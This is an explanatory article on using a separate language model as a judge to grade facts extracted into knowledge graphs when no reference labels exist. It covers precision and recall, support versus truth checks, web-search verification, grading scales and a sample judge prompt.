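# Using a hold-out language model to judge extracted facts without a gold standard

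## Extracted facts, missing reference labels and the model as judge

Information extraction turns ordinary text into small, structured facts that a computer can store, search and combine. Language models now do much of this work, and they produce facts faster than anyone can check them. A run over ten thousand scientific abstracts can yield more than a hundred thousand facts. In many fields, nobody has a list of correct answers to compare them with. A common substitute is to have a hold-out judge, a second language model that took no part in the extraction, grade each fact.

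Take a sentence about climate models: "CAM6 is the atmospheric component used within the CESM2 climate modeling framework." CESM2 is a climate model, and CAM6 is the part of it that simulates the atmosphere. An extraction program might draw four facts from the sentence:

- (CESM2, is a, climate modeling framework)
- (CESM2, has component, CAM6)
- (CAM6, simulates, atmosphere)
- (CAM6, has component, CESM2)

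The last fact has the right names and relation, but its subject and object are swapped, so the part now contains the whole. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this sentence and the reversed fact to illustrate a mistake that a language model could plausibly make, since CAM6 is the grammatical subject. The paper's system catches the error with a fixed rule about which types of thing can have components. Such a rule doesn't help when the subject and object are of the same type. "Gene A activates gene B" and its reverse would both pass, so a person or a model has to read the source sentence to tell them apart.

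Each of the four items is a triple, a fact written as subject, relation and object. The same content can be written as a claim, a short sentence that states one checkable fact ("CAM6 is a component of CESM2"). The extractor is the model or program that produces the facts. Triples that share names form a network called a knowledge graph.

The traditional way to score an extractor is to compare its output with a gold standard, a reference set of correct facts or labels made by people. The comparison gives two numbers:

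$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct extracted facts}}{\text{all extracted facts}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{facts in the text that the extractor found}}{\text{all facts in the text}}$$

The four triples above have a precision of 3/4. If the gold standard for the sentence contains only the three correct ones, their recall is 100%. An extractor can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. Yamamoto, Kabal and colleagues, in *Exploring LLM To Extract Knowledge Graph From Academic Abstracts*, compared several extractors on three computer science abstracts. On one abstract, G-T2KG, a 2024 system built on GPT-4, had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.39, while KGGen running on Gemini 2.5 Pro had a precision of 0.41 and a recall of 0.74. Which system is better depends on whether a wrong fact or a missing one does more harm.

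### Why there is often no gold standard

The most obvious reason reference labels are missing is the work needed to make them. Lermanda, Ojeda and Reutter, in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Construction from Text Without Supervision*, point out that reference graphs take significant expert effort and rarely exist for every domain. Xie, Fang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*, ran four language models over 9,978 abstracts on a family of cancer treatments and got 140,462 triples. Two experts labelled 151 of those, about one in a thousand.

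Experts also need a written rubric for labeling. In Xie and colleagues' first round of scoring, the two experts agreed on only 55% of the 51 triples, largely because one was stricter than the other. After both rescored the set under a written rubric, they agreed on 92%.

The lack of reference labels is a bigger problem in new domains, where extraction is most useful. Climate science has good controlled vocabularies, but according to Acharya and colleagues, these mainly describe datasets, and the relations between models remain scattered across thousands of papers. If a complete reference list of those relations existed, there would be no need to extract them.

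Wording also varies. An extractor that can name relations freely will write "inhibits" in one place and "reduces the activity of" in another, and no reference set can list every variant in advance. Yamamoto and colleagues found that their gold standard used single verbs almost throughout while some of the extractors wrote long compound relations, so they matched the triples by hand. Automatic string matching fails even on much simpler cases. Laskar, Jahan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction*, give the example of a gold standard that has "dex" where the extractor wrote "dexamethasone". An exact match scores this as an error although the drug is the same, and does likewise with "hepatic carcinoma" for "liver cancer".

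Even when a gold standard exists, it may not be very good. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026) looks at cases where an extractor and the gold standard point to different entries in a knowledge base. Judges called the gold entry incorrect in 65% of the sampled cases for a Qwen extractor and 63% for GPT-4.1. The judges can also be wrong, so these are not error rates for the gold standard, but they are high enough to warrant caution about blaming the extractor for every mismatch. Differences of convention, often over which relation label to use, also lower the measured score. Counting them as correct raises precision from 0.42 to 0.54 in one case and from 0.31 to 0.42 in another.

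### Labelling a sample by hand

The older solution is to have people label a random sample of the extracted facts and use the share labelled correct to estimate the accuracy of the whole collection. *KGEval* (2016) describes an early system of this sort. Crowdworkers labelled some facts, and the system inferred the correctness of others from the dependencies between facts.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, timed the human part. An annotator first has to work out which thing a name refers to (is this Michael Jordan the basketball player or the computer scientist?) and then has to find evidence for the stated relation. The first step took about 45 seconds per entity and the second about 25 seconds per triple, which gives a simple cost formula:

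$$\text{cost} \approx 45\text{ s} \times \text{entities} + 25\text{ s} \times \text{triples}$$

A triple about a new entity therefore takes about 70 seconds to label, and each further triple about the same entity takes only 25, so sampling several triples per entity saves time. On a graph of film facts, labelling 174 triples about 174 different entities took 3.53 hours, while labelling 178 triples about 24 entities took 1.4 hours. Both samples put the graph's accuracy at around 90%, plus or minus five points. *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* (Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, 2026) still uses the same two figures to calculate annotation time.

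A person can label a well-designed sample in an hour or two and get a single estimate for the whole collection, with a proper margin of error. But that estimate does not show which of the unlabelled facts are wrong, and anyone who wants to delete the bad ones needs a label on every fact. At 25 seconds each, with no time allowed for identifying entities, labelling the 140,462 cancer triples would take about 975 hours. The real figure is surely higher, since a fact about a film is easier to check than a finding in immunology.

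Researchers still label samples by hand, now often alongside an automatic judge. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) uses both. One author labelled 200 triples, a second author labelled 100 of those, and the two agreed on 90.

### The language model as judge

Asking a language model for the labels removes most of the human work. The practice began in chatbot development, where developers needed to know which of two free-form answers people would prefer, and human ratings were slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, used GPT-4 and other models of the time as judges, called the approach "LLM-as-a-judge" and made the first systematic study of it. They described three set-ups, in which the judge compares two answers, scores a single answer, or scores an answer against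 a reference solution. GPT-4's choices matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. Developers have since trained models specifically for judging, including JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus (*FairJudge*, 2026).

The 80% figure is dated, and it concerns preferences. Chatbot answers are graded on what people like, which can include clarity, politeness and thoroughness. A judge of extracted triples has to decide whether the three parts of each triple form a correct statement. It usually has no rival answer to compare the triple with, and its verdict is typically some version of correct, uncertain or incorrect. The errors can also be very small changes in wording, as with the reversed triple about CAM6.

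*Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the judge a source document and the triples an extractor drew from it. The judge must decide whether the document supports the meaning of each triple or the triple is "hallucinated", without considering style or helpfulness. It may accept paraphrases and direct inferences but may not use outside knowledge, so a true triple still fails if the document doesn't support it.

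In the chatbot work, GPT-4 graded answers to ten mathematics questions and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 gradings with the ordinary prompt, but in 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution. This finding seems to carry over to extracted facts. Current models are far better at mathematics, but a judge with something to check against should still do better than one without. Where a gold standard exists, the judge can check against that. Laskar and colleagues show their judge the text, the human-made gold relations and the extractor's output, and ask how many of the extracted relations are correct. This avoids the "dex" problem but requires gold relations. When they are missing, the source text is the obvious thing to check against.

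Gao and colleagues objected that some of the labels inferred in KGEval would be wrong and that it was hard to assess how much these errors biased the final estimate. The same objection applies to labels from a language model, so the choice of judge matters.

### Two senses of "hold-out"

The term "hold-out" comes from machine learning, where held-out data are examples that a model did not see in training. In the weak sense, a hold-out judge is any judge that did not produce the facts it grades. In the strict sense, it also comes from a different model family, as when a Claude model grades the output of a Gemini model. The strict sense matters because related models may miss the same errors, and a judge may rate output from its own family more favourably. *LeMat-Synth* (2025) tested four judges for this preference and found a substantial one only in Gemini 3 Flash.

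Whether a judge counts as hold-out depends on the pairing of judge and extractor, and a single study can contain several kinds of pairing. Xie and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 both as judge and as one of their four extractors. It was a hold-out in the strict sense for triples from GLM, Kimi and Qwen, but not for its own. Acharya and colleagues extracted triples with Gemini and judged them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is a hold-out in the weak sense at best.

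*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) sets a slightly different task, in which models write what they know about a subject from memory instead of extracting facts from a text. The judge is a separate model, Gemma 4 26B, which is a strict hold-out for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 but only a weak one for the three Gemma 3 models tested.

### Why fact-by-fact verdicts leave out recall

Even an independent judge evaluates only what the extractor wrote down. Acharya and colleagues measure quality as the number of triples that the judge accepts divided by the number of triples in the output. This "precision-like" measure, as they call it, needs no exhaustive gold standard, but it doesn't account for true facts missing from the output. Their pipeline starts with 39,964 candidates, discards 16,637 and keeps 23,327, of which the judge accepts 98.96%. That percentage would be the same if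 half of the discarded triples had been true, or if the papers contained ten times as many facts that the extractor never found.

An extractor can therefore improve its score by producing fewer and safer facts. Xie and colleagues compared four models on the same abstracts. Qwen produced 20,122 triples and DeepSeek 45,957, but experts estimated similar precision for the two, 0.885 and 0.918, with overlapping margins of error. If those rates held across all the triples, Qwen produced roughly 18,000 correct ones and DeepSeek roughly 42,000, a difference that the precision figures don't reflect. About two thirds of the distinct facts in Qwen's graph appeared in none of the other three graphs, so it was not just a smaller version of DeepSeek's.

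With a gold standard, we can count the facts an extractor missed. The five extractor set-ups in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* recovered between 1,485 and 3,860 of 17,284 gold facts, or 9% to 22%. Further judging cannot recover the rest. Only more extraction can, and its gains were also small. The best of three ways of going back over 50 documents added 54 correct facts.

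Measuring recall requires a list of facts that the model should have produced. Giordano and Razniewski build such a list for each subject from its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, then have the judge decide whether each item follows from what the model wrote. GPT-5 Nano had a precision of 82.7% and a recall of 8.9%, against 39.3% and 34.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, so on precision alone GPT-5 Nano would look twice as good. The recall figures are relative to the list, which is incomplete. In a check on 100 subjects, 20 documents contained on average 55% of the information found in 50 documents.

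*Beyond Explicit Edges* (2026) takes the same approach to knowledge graphs, using a judge to check whether a known target fact follows from the triples in the graph. Both methods need a list of known facts, which a new field lacks. Lermanda and colleagues estimate coverage without a reference or a judge. They turn each triple into a sentence and compare it with the sentences of the source using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.

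## What a verdict is checked against: the source, outside evidence or the judge's memory

A verdict of "correct" can mean that a passage supports the triple, or that the triple is true. The judge can check support by carefully reading the passage alone, but the passage is just one piece of evidence about whether the triple is true.

When the source is reliable and the extractor copies it faithfully, both checks give the same answer. They come apart in cases like these, with invented passages about nivolumab, a cancer drug that blocks a protein called PD-1:

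| Passage | Triple | Supported? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nivolumab blocks CTLA-4." | (nivolumab, targets, CTLA-4) | Yes | No |
| "Patients received nivolumab every two weeks." | (nivolumab, targets, PD-1) | No | Yes |
| "Nivolumab may prolong survival in patients whose tumours produce PD-L1." | (nivolumab, prolongs, survival) | No, the passage is weaker | For some patients |

The CTLA-4 triple matches its source sentence, but that sentence is false (a different drug, ipilimumab, blocks CTLA-4). Someone testing the extractor should accept the triple, but someone filling a medical database should reject it.

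The PD-1 triple is true, but the extractor must have added it from its training. A support check rightly rejects it, because nobody can trace it to the passage and an extractor that adds facts from memory will sometimes add false ones.

The survival triple leaves out "may" and the type of patient. This is an easy mistake for an extractor to make because a triple has no slot for a condition. A strict judge rejects the triple, while a lenient one accepts it because the drug and the outcome are right. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, found a similar problem in papers on perovskite solar cells. These papers report efficiencies for control cells and early versions as well as for the best cell, so a judge given an excerpt that mentions 16.5% often cannot tell which cell the number belongs to. On questions about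 a single paper, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 30% of the wrong answers even when given retrieved passages.

A triple can also be malformed even when the fact is in the text. *GraphMERT* (2025), which describes a method for building knowledge graphs from text, therefore has the judge check the triple's logic as well as its support. The triple (beta-receptor, part of, plasma membrane) passes because "part of" is a structural relation and the receptor is a constituent of the membrane. The triple (Victoria Street railway station, distance from, Maitland railway station), from the GPTKB 2.0 knowledge base, fails such a test because it contains no distance, although both stations exist.

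### Checking against the source passage

In the simplest set-up, a program looks up the passage the extractor worked from and gives it to the judge with the triple and a rule for deciding. The judge returns a verdict, often with a short reason. The passage can be a whole document, a section or a quotation that the extractor had to supply. The climate pipeline of Acharya and colleagues uses such quotations, and a program first confirms that each one occurs in the paper. A short quotation is quick to check, but it may leave out a neighbouring sentence that states a condition on the extracted fact.

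*FinReflectKG* (Dimino, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this set-up on the annual reports that large US companies file with the financial regulator. The judge is Qwen3-32B, and its prompt includes the instruction "Do NOT infer or add information beyond the text". In one worked example, the sentence "OpenAI signed a $1B deal with Microsoft in 2024 in Texas" supports (OpenAI, signed, $1B deal) but not (OpenAI, buy, Microsoft).

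Whoever writes the judge's prompt has to decide how much inference to allow. Dimino and colleagues rule out "bridging inferences", while the prompt in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* allows direct inferences, so the same triple could pass under one prompt and fail under the other. A triple can also be supported by the text without being clear or specific. Dimino and colleagues score clarity and specificity separately as "precision", which is not the usual meaning of the word. With their simplest extraction method, the judge found 87% of the triples faithful to the text but only 56% clear and specific.

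A support check typically fails because the judge relies on its memory, which can happen even when it is told to use only the text. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with thirteen judges. It took questions with known answers and replaced the reference answer with a wrong one. For example, it replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. It then asked each judge whether a candidate answer matched the reference. To follow the instructions, the judge only has to accept "Joyce John II" and reject "Buffon".

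On science questions, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, graded 98.5% of answers correctly with the original references and 49.8% with the replaced ones. Results for newer models varied. Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but the version that reasons before answering fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. GPT-5 fell from 97.6% to 95.3%, and it lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. Larger models did not generally do better.

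Several results suggest that the judge's memory caused the losses. The losses almost disappeared when the replacement answer matched the judge's memory. They were larger when the replacement was a famous person, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. Changing the prompt helped only partly. With GPT-4o on the science questions, a stricter instruction cut the loss from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 66.2.

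The judges' most common mistake was to reject an answer that matched the replaced reference. The equivalent in extraction is to reject a triple that the passage supports because it contradicts what the model learned in training. This would particularly affect papers that overturn an accepted result, which are among the most valuable to extract from. The effect should be smaller for an obscure gene or a new material, because the judge has little memory of it. Lee and colleagues tested question answering, not fact verification, so the size of the effect on triples is unknown. It is easy to measure for a particular judge, though, by changing a fact in a few dozen passages, changing the triples to match, and counting how many the judge still accepts.

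### Searching for outside evidence

A truth check needs evidence from beyond the source, and the usual way to get it is a web search. Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, built a typical version:

1. A language model rewrites the triple as an ordinary sentence, because database labels such as "isMarriedTo" make poor search terms.
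2. The model writes up to ten questions about the sentence, and a ranking model picks the three that are closest to it in meaning.
3. A program sends the sentence and the three questions to Google, collects up to 100 pages for each, and throws out pages from the source that the knowledge graph came from.
4. A ranking model picks the ten most relevant pages, and a program cuts them into short overlapping passages. The judge reads these with the triple and answers true or false.

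Fetching the pages took nearly six minutes per fact. The filter in step 3 prevents circular checking. DBpedia, one of the knowledge graphs in the test, draws its facts from Wikipedia, so finding a fact on Wikipedia would only confirm that DBpedia had copied it. Similarly, if the search returns the paper that an extracted triple came from, or a review that cites that paper, the truth check can become a support check without anyone noticing.

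The five judges in this test are all small models from 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the comparison between judging with and without search is still useful. Shami and colleagues report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, separately for true and false facts. On FactBench, a set of 2,800 facts with ten kinds of relation, search helped every judge. GPT-4o mini went from 0.52 to 0.91 on true facts and from 0.72 to 0.90 on false ones. The false facts in FactBench are altered versions of true ones, and a search would turn up the original fairly easily. On DBpedia, with 1,092 kinds of relation, the results were mixed. Two of the five judges got worse on true facts, and none scored above 0.40 on false ones. Only 15% of the DBpedia facts are false, which makes a high score on them harder to reach.

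Search often fails because the query misses evidence that exists. *AgentKGV* (2026) points out that a triple is a very compressed form of a fact and that documents word the same fact in other ways, so a single search on the triple is often unreliable. It rewrites the query and searches again. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (Adam and Kliegr, 2024) shows how much a judge can miss when it compares biomedical statements only with retrieved text and doesn't use its own knowledge. Of the statements that the system confirmed, 88% were true, but it confirmed only 44% of the true ones. The test had equal numbers of true and false statements, so the system wrongly confirmed about 6% of the false ones. Failure to confirm a statement is therefore only weak evidence that it is false, though confirmation is strong evidence that it is true.

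Even relevant documents may not cover the claim. Han and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 4,530 answers to 755 questions about solar cells, with correct answers computed from a database of 45,441 devices. They measured how well its verdicts matched the truth with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.982 when the judge saw the computed answer. With up to eight retrieved passages instead, it was 0.576, hardly better than the 0.557 with only the question and the answer. Many of the questions asked for a median or a trend across a large number of papers, which eight passages cannot establish. A triple from a single sentence is much narrower than these answers, but one such as (material A, has higher average efficiency than, material B) would raise the same problem.

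More complete evidence helps judges recognize correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) looks at 26 answers that human annotators considered correct but the paper's reference labels marked wrong, which mostly indicates that the references were incomplete. Language-model judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

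### The evaluation of GPTKB 2.0

The largest collection evaluated in this way is GPTKB 2.0, which *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* introduced in August 2026. GPT-5.1 generated its 38.4 million triples from memory, so there is no source passage to check them against. The evaluation instead checks triples using web search and assigns one of four labels: true (web sources directly support the triple), plausible (they are consistent with it but don't attest it), implausible (they are inconsistent with it) or false (they contradict it).

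People labelled 200 triples and a language-model judge labelled 1,000 others:

| | True | Plausible | Implausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (200 triples) | 94.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Judge (1,000 triples) | 92.8% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

The human and judge shares of true triples are less than two percentage points apart. The two human annotators differed more from each other, as the second labelled half of the 200 triples and called 90% of them true. The judge found proportionally fewer false triples than the people did, but the counts are tiny, at 5 of 1,000 against 4 of 200. Because the people and the judge labelled different samples, their similar totals don't show whether they would have agreed on any particular triple.

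The judge in this table, which the paper does not name, also received a short description of each subject. The description helps establish whether "Munich" is the city or the film. However, GPT-5.1 wrote both the descriptions and the triples, and the paper acknowledges that this could bias the judge.

The paper also compares three judges that were given only the triple and could search the web. Llama-4-Scout used search queries built from a template, while Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote their own.

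| Judge | Search queries | True | Plausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | Fixed template | 79.9% | 0% | 19.9% |
| Opus 4.7 | Its own | 76.2% | 19.2% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its own | 83.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |

Read alone, the last column suggests that about a fifth of the knowledge base is false, or less than a fiftieth, depending on the judge. The paper interprets this gap as a sign that judges writing their own queries is important. That may be right, since a bad query finds nothing. But the model and the query method changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Another possible explanation is that Llama-4-Scout called a triple false whenever it found no evidence for it. It never used the label "plausible", and its 19.9% "false" is close to the 20.9% that Opus 4.7 called either plausible or false. A judge that searches needs a separate label for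 "no evidence found", and someone has to check that the judge uses it.

All three judges also called fewer triples true than the judge with descriptions (76% to 84%, against 92.8%). Some of that difference may come from clearer subjects and some from the bias that the paper mentions, but we can't tell how much each contributes without knowing which model produced the 92.8%.

### Relying on the judge's memory

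The simplest set-up gives the judge no evidence. The judge receives the triple, perhaps rewritten as a sentence, and answers from what it learned in training. This avoids storing passages or running searches, and it can work reasonably well for well-known facts. In the FactBench test, Gemma2, a 2024 model with nine billion parameters, scored 0.75 on true facts and 0.74 on false ones when answering from memory with a plain prompt.

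The judge's memory is least reliable for obscure facts. *AgentKGV* notes that models are prone to error on specialised relations that they rarely saw in training, and Marchesin and colleagues consider language models unreliable as direct estimators of a knowledge graph's accuracy because of such gaps and hallucinations. This is a problem for extraction, which is usually meant to find obscure facts. A brand-new finding cannot be in the judge's memory, so the judge can only assess whether it sounds right.

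In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge can grade answers to questions it cannot answer itself. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions, and three annotators graded every answer. The questions included 160 new ones on business and finance, with reference answers written by human experts. Five of the models, all from 2024, then served as judges. Each graded the answers with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human reference.

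The human reference mattered a great deal on questions the judge had itself answered wrongly, but made little difference on those it had answered correctly. Working from its own wrong answers, GPT-4o reached a kappa of only 0.14 when it had to choose the more correct of two responses. With human references, the small Qwen 2.5 7B sometimes judged better than GPT-4o without them. It didn't matter much who wrote the reference as long as it was correct, but wrong references led judges to reject correct answers.

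*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) turns the same idea into a mathematical model, in which a judge without a reference has to solve the question again to grade it. The model applies only to questions with a single answer and to judges with no rubric or outside evidence. Grading a bare triple from memory closely fits these conditions. To grade "CTLA-4" as nivolumab's target, the judge has to recall the correct target, and today's stronger models have the same limitation on facts they can't recall.

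A support check is different, because the passage serves as the reference answer. The judge only needs to see whether the passage and the triple agree, so it doesn't need to know what nivolumab targets. This is closest to the condition in *No Free Labels* with human references, where even the small judge did well. The paper's main finding therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence against support checks on facts that are new to the judge.

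A source passage can be less helpful than the references in *No Free Labels*. Those were complete solutions to the question, while a passage may only hint at the fact or leave out half of it, and the solar-cell results show how little such text can help. The judge also has to understand the passage. If the triple follows only from a table of results, an unexplained abbreviation or a definition three pages earlier, the judge has to work out the connection, so its own competence matters again. And a wrong passage, like a wrong reference, leads to a wrong conclusion about the world. Even a judge that compares the triple with the passage perfectly will accept the false triple (nivolumab, targets, CTLA-4) if the paper states it.

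## Grading a fact as correct, uncertain or incorrect

Once the judge has its evidence, it needs a set of grades and a rule for choosing between them. The choice of grades matters most for facts like (nivolumab, prolongs, survival) when the claim in the source sentence is only that the drug may prolong survival in some patients. With two grades, the judge has to accept or reject the triple, but a third grade, usually called "uncertain", allows it to do neither. Schemes differ widely in when they use this grade, and they also count it differently in the final score.

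### A sample prompt

This prompt asks for a support check on the survival triple, with an invented passage as evidence:

```
TASK
Decide whether the passage supports the triple. Use only the passage
and ignore anything else you know about the subject.

PASSAGE
"Nivolumab may prolong survival in patients whose tumours produce
PD-L1. Patients received the drug every two weeks."

TRIPLE
(nivolumab, prolongs, survival)

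The hold-out model grades a triple as correct if the passage states or directly implies it, and as incorrect if the passage states something that conflicts with it. If the passage does not mention the triple, the model grades it as uncertain, never as incorrect. A triple is also uncertain if the passage supports only part of it, or both supports it and conflicts with it.

OUTPUT
One JSON object with these fields:
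quote     the deciding words, copied exactly, or "" if there are none
verdict   correct, uncertain or incorrect
cause     for uncertain only: silent, partial or conflicting
reason    at most 20 words
```

The output should look something like this (JSON is a text format that programs can read):

```
{"quote": "may prolong survival in patients whose tumours produce PD-L1",
 "verdict": "uncertain",
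 "cause": "partial",
 "reason": "The triple drops 'may' and the restriction to some patients."}
```

The quote makes the verdict easier to check. A program can search the passage for the exact words, and if they aren't there, the quote is fabricated and the verdict shouldn't count. A match shows only that the words are in the passage, so a person may still want to compare them with the triple.

The definition of "incorrect" requires a statement that conflicts with the triple. Without this requirement, a judge may call a fact false just because the passage doesn't mention it. The prompt in *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) illustrates this with three worked examples. If a claim dates a school to 1920 and the evidence gives 1850, the evidence refutes the claim. If the evidence only places the school in Paris, it is insufficient. Giordano and Razniewski add a rule that tells the judge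 to answer that it cannot determine the truth when passages conflict.

The order of the output fields may matter too, because a language model writes its answer from left to right. Dimino and colleagues ask for the verdict first and then a reason of up to 15 words. They cite studies in which long reasoning made judges drift off topic, but they don't compare this order with the reverse. The sample above puts the quote first, so the judge has to find its evidence before giving a verdict.

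### Two grades or five

Dimino and colleagues use only two grades, 1 and 0, and tell the judge to return 0 whenever it is uncertain. They chose this rule because language-model judges tend to be lenient. It suits a financial database in which a false fact does more harm than a missing one, but it makes a 0 harder to interpret. The share of triples that the judge found faithful to the text fell from 87% with the simplest extraction method to 79% when a second model standardised the first one's output. The drop could mean that the second model introduced errors or that its wording left the judge in doubt, since both are graded 0. Dimino and colleagues call their method a reliable alternative to human annotation but report no comparison with human labels.

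A longer scale records degrees of doubt, but someone then has to choose a cut-off. *RELRaE* (Hannah, de Berardinis and colleagues, 2025) uses five grades: "No", "Unlikely", "Possible", "Likely" and "Yes". The system names the relations in a data format for chemistry laboratories, so the judge grades whether a name fits, not whether a fact is true. For example, "hasBarcode" is a good name for the relation between a sample and its barcode. GPT-4o proposes the names and Gemini 2.0 Flash grades them. The system keeps names graded "Likely" or "Yes" and replaces the rest with simpler names made by fixed rules.

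The results depend heavily on that cut-off. In a sample of 60 names refined by GPT-4o, the judge accepted 43% with the cut-off at "Likely" and 95% with it at "Possible". Lowering the cut-off also raised a domain expert's agreement with the judge from 41.7% to 93.3%. But at the lower cut-off the judge hardly filters the names, and it also accepted 88% of those made by fixed rules alone. Hannah and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether "Possible" is a real assessment or just means that a name wasn't clearly wrong.

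People also find it hard to tell neighbouring grades apart. *AuthTrace* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 3 for answers to questions about an author's collected writings. One annotator scored 200 answers that a Qwen model had judged, and their scores differed mainly over whether a partly correct answer deserved a 1 or a 2.

### From FActScore to VeriScore

Two-grade scoring of short claims became common with a 2023 method for checking biographies written by language models. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that many sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Some earlier work had given such sentences a "partial support" label, but Min and colleagues thought its definition could be subjective and lead to low agreement. They instead split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and labelled each fact as supported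 or not supported by Wikipedia:

$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{\text{atomic facts supported by the source}}{\text{all atomic facts}}$$

The average was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, all models of that time. The human annotators had a third label, "irrelevant", for facts that had nothing to do with the person, and the published scores keep these facts in the denominator. Excluding them would have raised PerplexityAI's score to about 85%, so the treatment of a third label could change a result by about 14 points.

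The label "not supported" covered several problems. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and found that a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. One biography, for instance, gave 2023 as the year the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen, but Wikipedia gives 2020. Another seven facts were missing from Wikipedia where one would expect a mention. For example, the page of an actress who supposedly starred in *Cleopatra* doesn't mention the film. The remaining ten included subjective statements and annotators' mistakes.

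A year later, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, defined three labels to separate these cases. They treat a claim as a set of parts and compare each part with search results:

- **Supported:** the evidence supports every part.
- **Contradicted:** the evidence contradicts at least one part.
- **Inconclusive:** the evidence neither supports nor contradicts some part, or different results support and contradict the same part.

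"Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" has three parts (the founding, the year and the place), and a wrong year alone makes the whole claim contradicted. Three annotators labelled 320 claims written by language models. They found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive, 128 because the evidence left something out and 7 because it conflicted.

Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" with "inconclusive" for all their later experiments. VeriScore therefore defines three labels but scores with two, so Saeed and Razniewski's description of it as a three-label scheme is true only of the definitions. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version, also sorts claims into supported and unsupported. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, calculates factuality as the share of claims that are supported.

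Merging the labels does little harm when comparing chatbots on how much they can substantiate, but for someone cleaning a database, it puts 9 claims that are probably false in the same group as 135 that may well be true. The proportions also depend on the evidence, and VeriScore gave its judge only the titles and short snippets of up to ten search results, which will often not settle a detail that the full page would.

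### What "uncertain" can mean

A judge can have several reasons for withholding a verdict, and each calls for a different response:

| Cause | Example | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is silent | A passage gives the dose of a drug but not its target | More evidence |
| The evidence supports only part of the fact | The passage has "may prolong survival" | Adding the missing condition |
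| The evidence conflicts | Two trials report opposite results | Comparing the trials |
| The fact is unclear | A triple gives "distance from" but no distance | Rewriting or deleting it |
| The judge has low confidence | The passage is long and technical | Another attempt or a stronger judge |
| Several judges disagree | Two accept the fact and one rejects it | Reading their reasons |

The first three are usually about the evidence, and a judge can be prompted to distinguish them. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) includes a prompt for breaking a claim into smaller claims and labelling each as "supports", "refutes", "insufficient" (the evidence establishes nothing either way) or "mixed" (it points both ways). The paper's main finding is that judges under-use such non-committal verdicts even when their instructions allow them.

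"Partial" can mean two opposite things. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, use it when a claim goes further than its evidence. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) uses it when an answer is correct as far as it goes but leaves out some of the reference. For extracted facts, going further than the evidence is an error in the fact, while leaving something out is mostly a matter of recall, since nobody expects one triple to contain everything in the passage. But if the triple leaves out a condition, it becomes too broad and claims more than the passage supports.

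*GPTKB v1.5* (2025) is a collection of 100 million triples that GPT-4.1 generated from memory. People who checked 100 of the triples judged 75% true, 14% false and 11% in between. An automated check of 1,000 triples judged 75.5% true, 19.5% false and 5% plausible. The paper attributes most of the undecidable cases to triples with incomprehensible parts, which more evidence would not fix. The automated judge may have called some of these unclear triples false, but the human sample of 100 is too small to be sure.

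A judge's confidence is separate from the label it gives. It can be almost certain that a passage doesn't address a triple, or it can call a triple correct while giving that verdict only a 55% chance of being right. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) asks for a probability for each of the labels "supported", "contradicted" and "unknown". A high probability for "unknown" means that the evidence is probably insufficient, while similar probabilities for all three mean that the judge can't decide which label applies. A single "uncertain" grade wouldn't distinguish these two cases.

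Disagreement is visible only when there is more than one judge. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026), which builds a knowledge graph about hospital software, has a panel vote on each criterion separately and keeps every vote. The votes show, for example, whether the judges disagreed about a fact's meaning or its evidence, which a majority verdict alone would hide.

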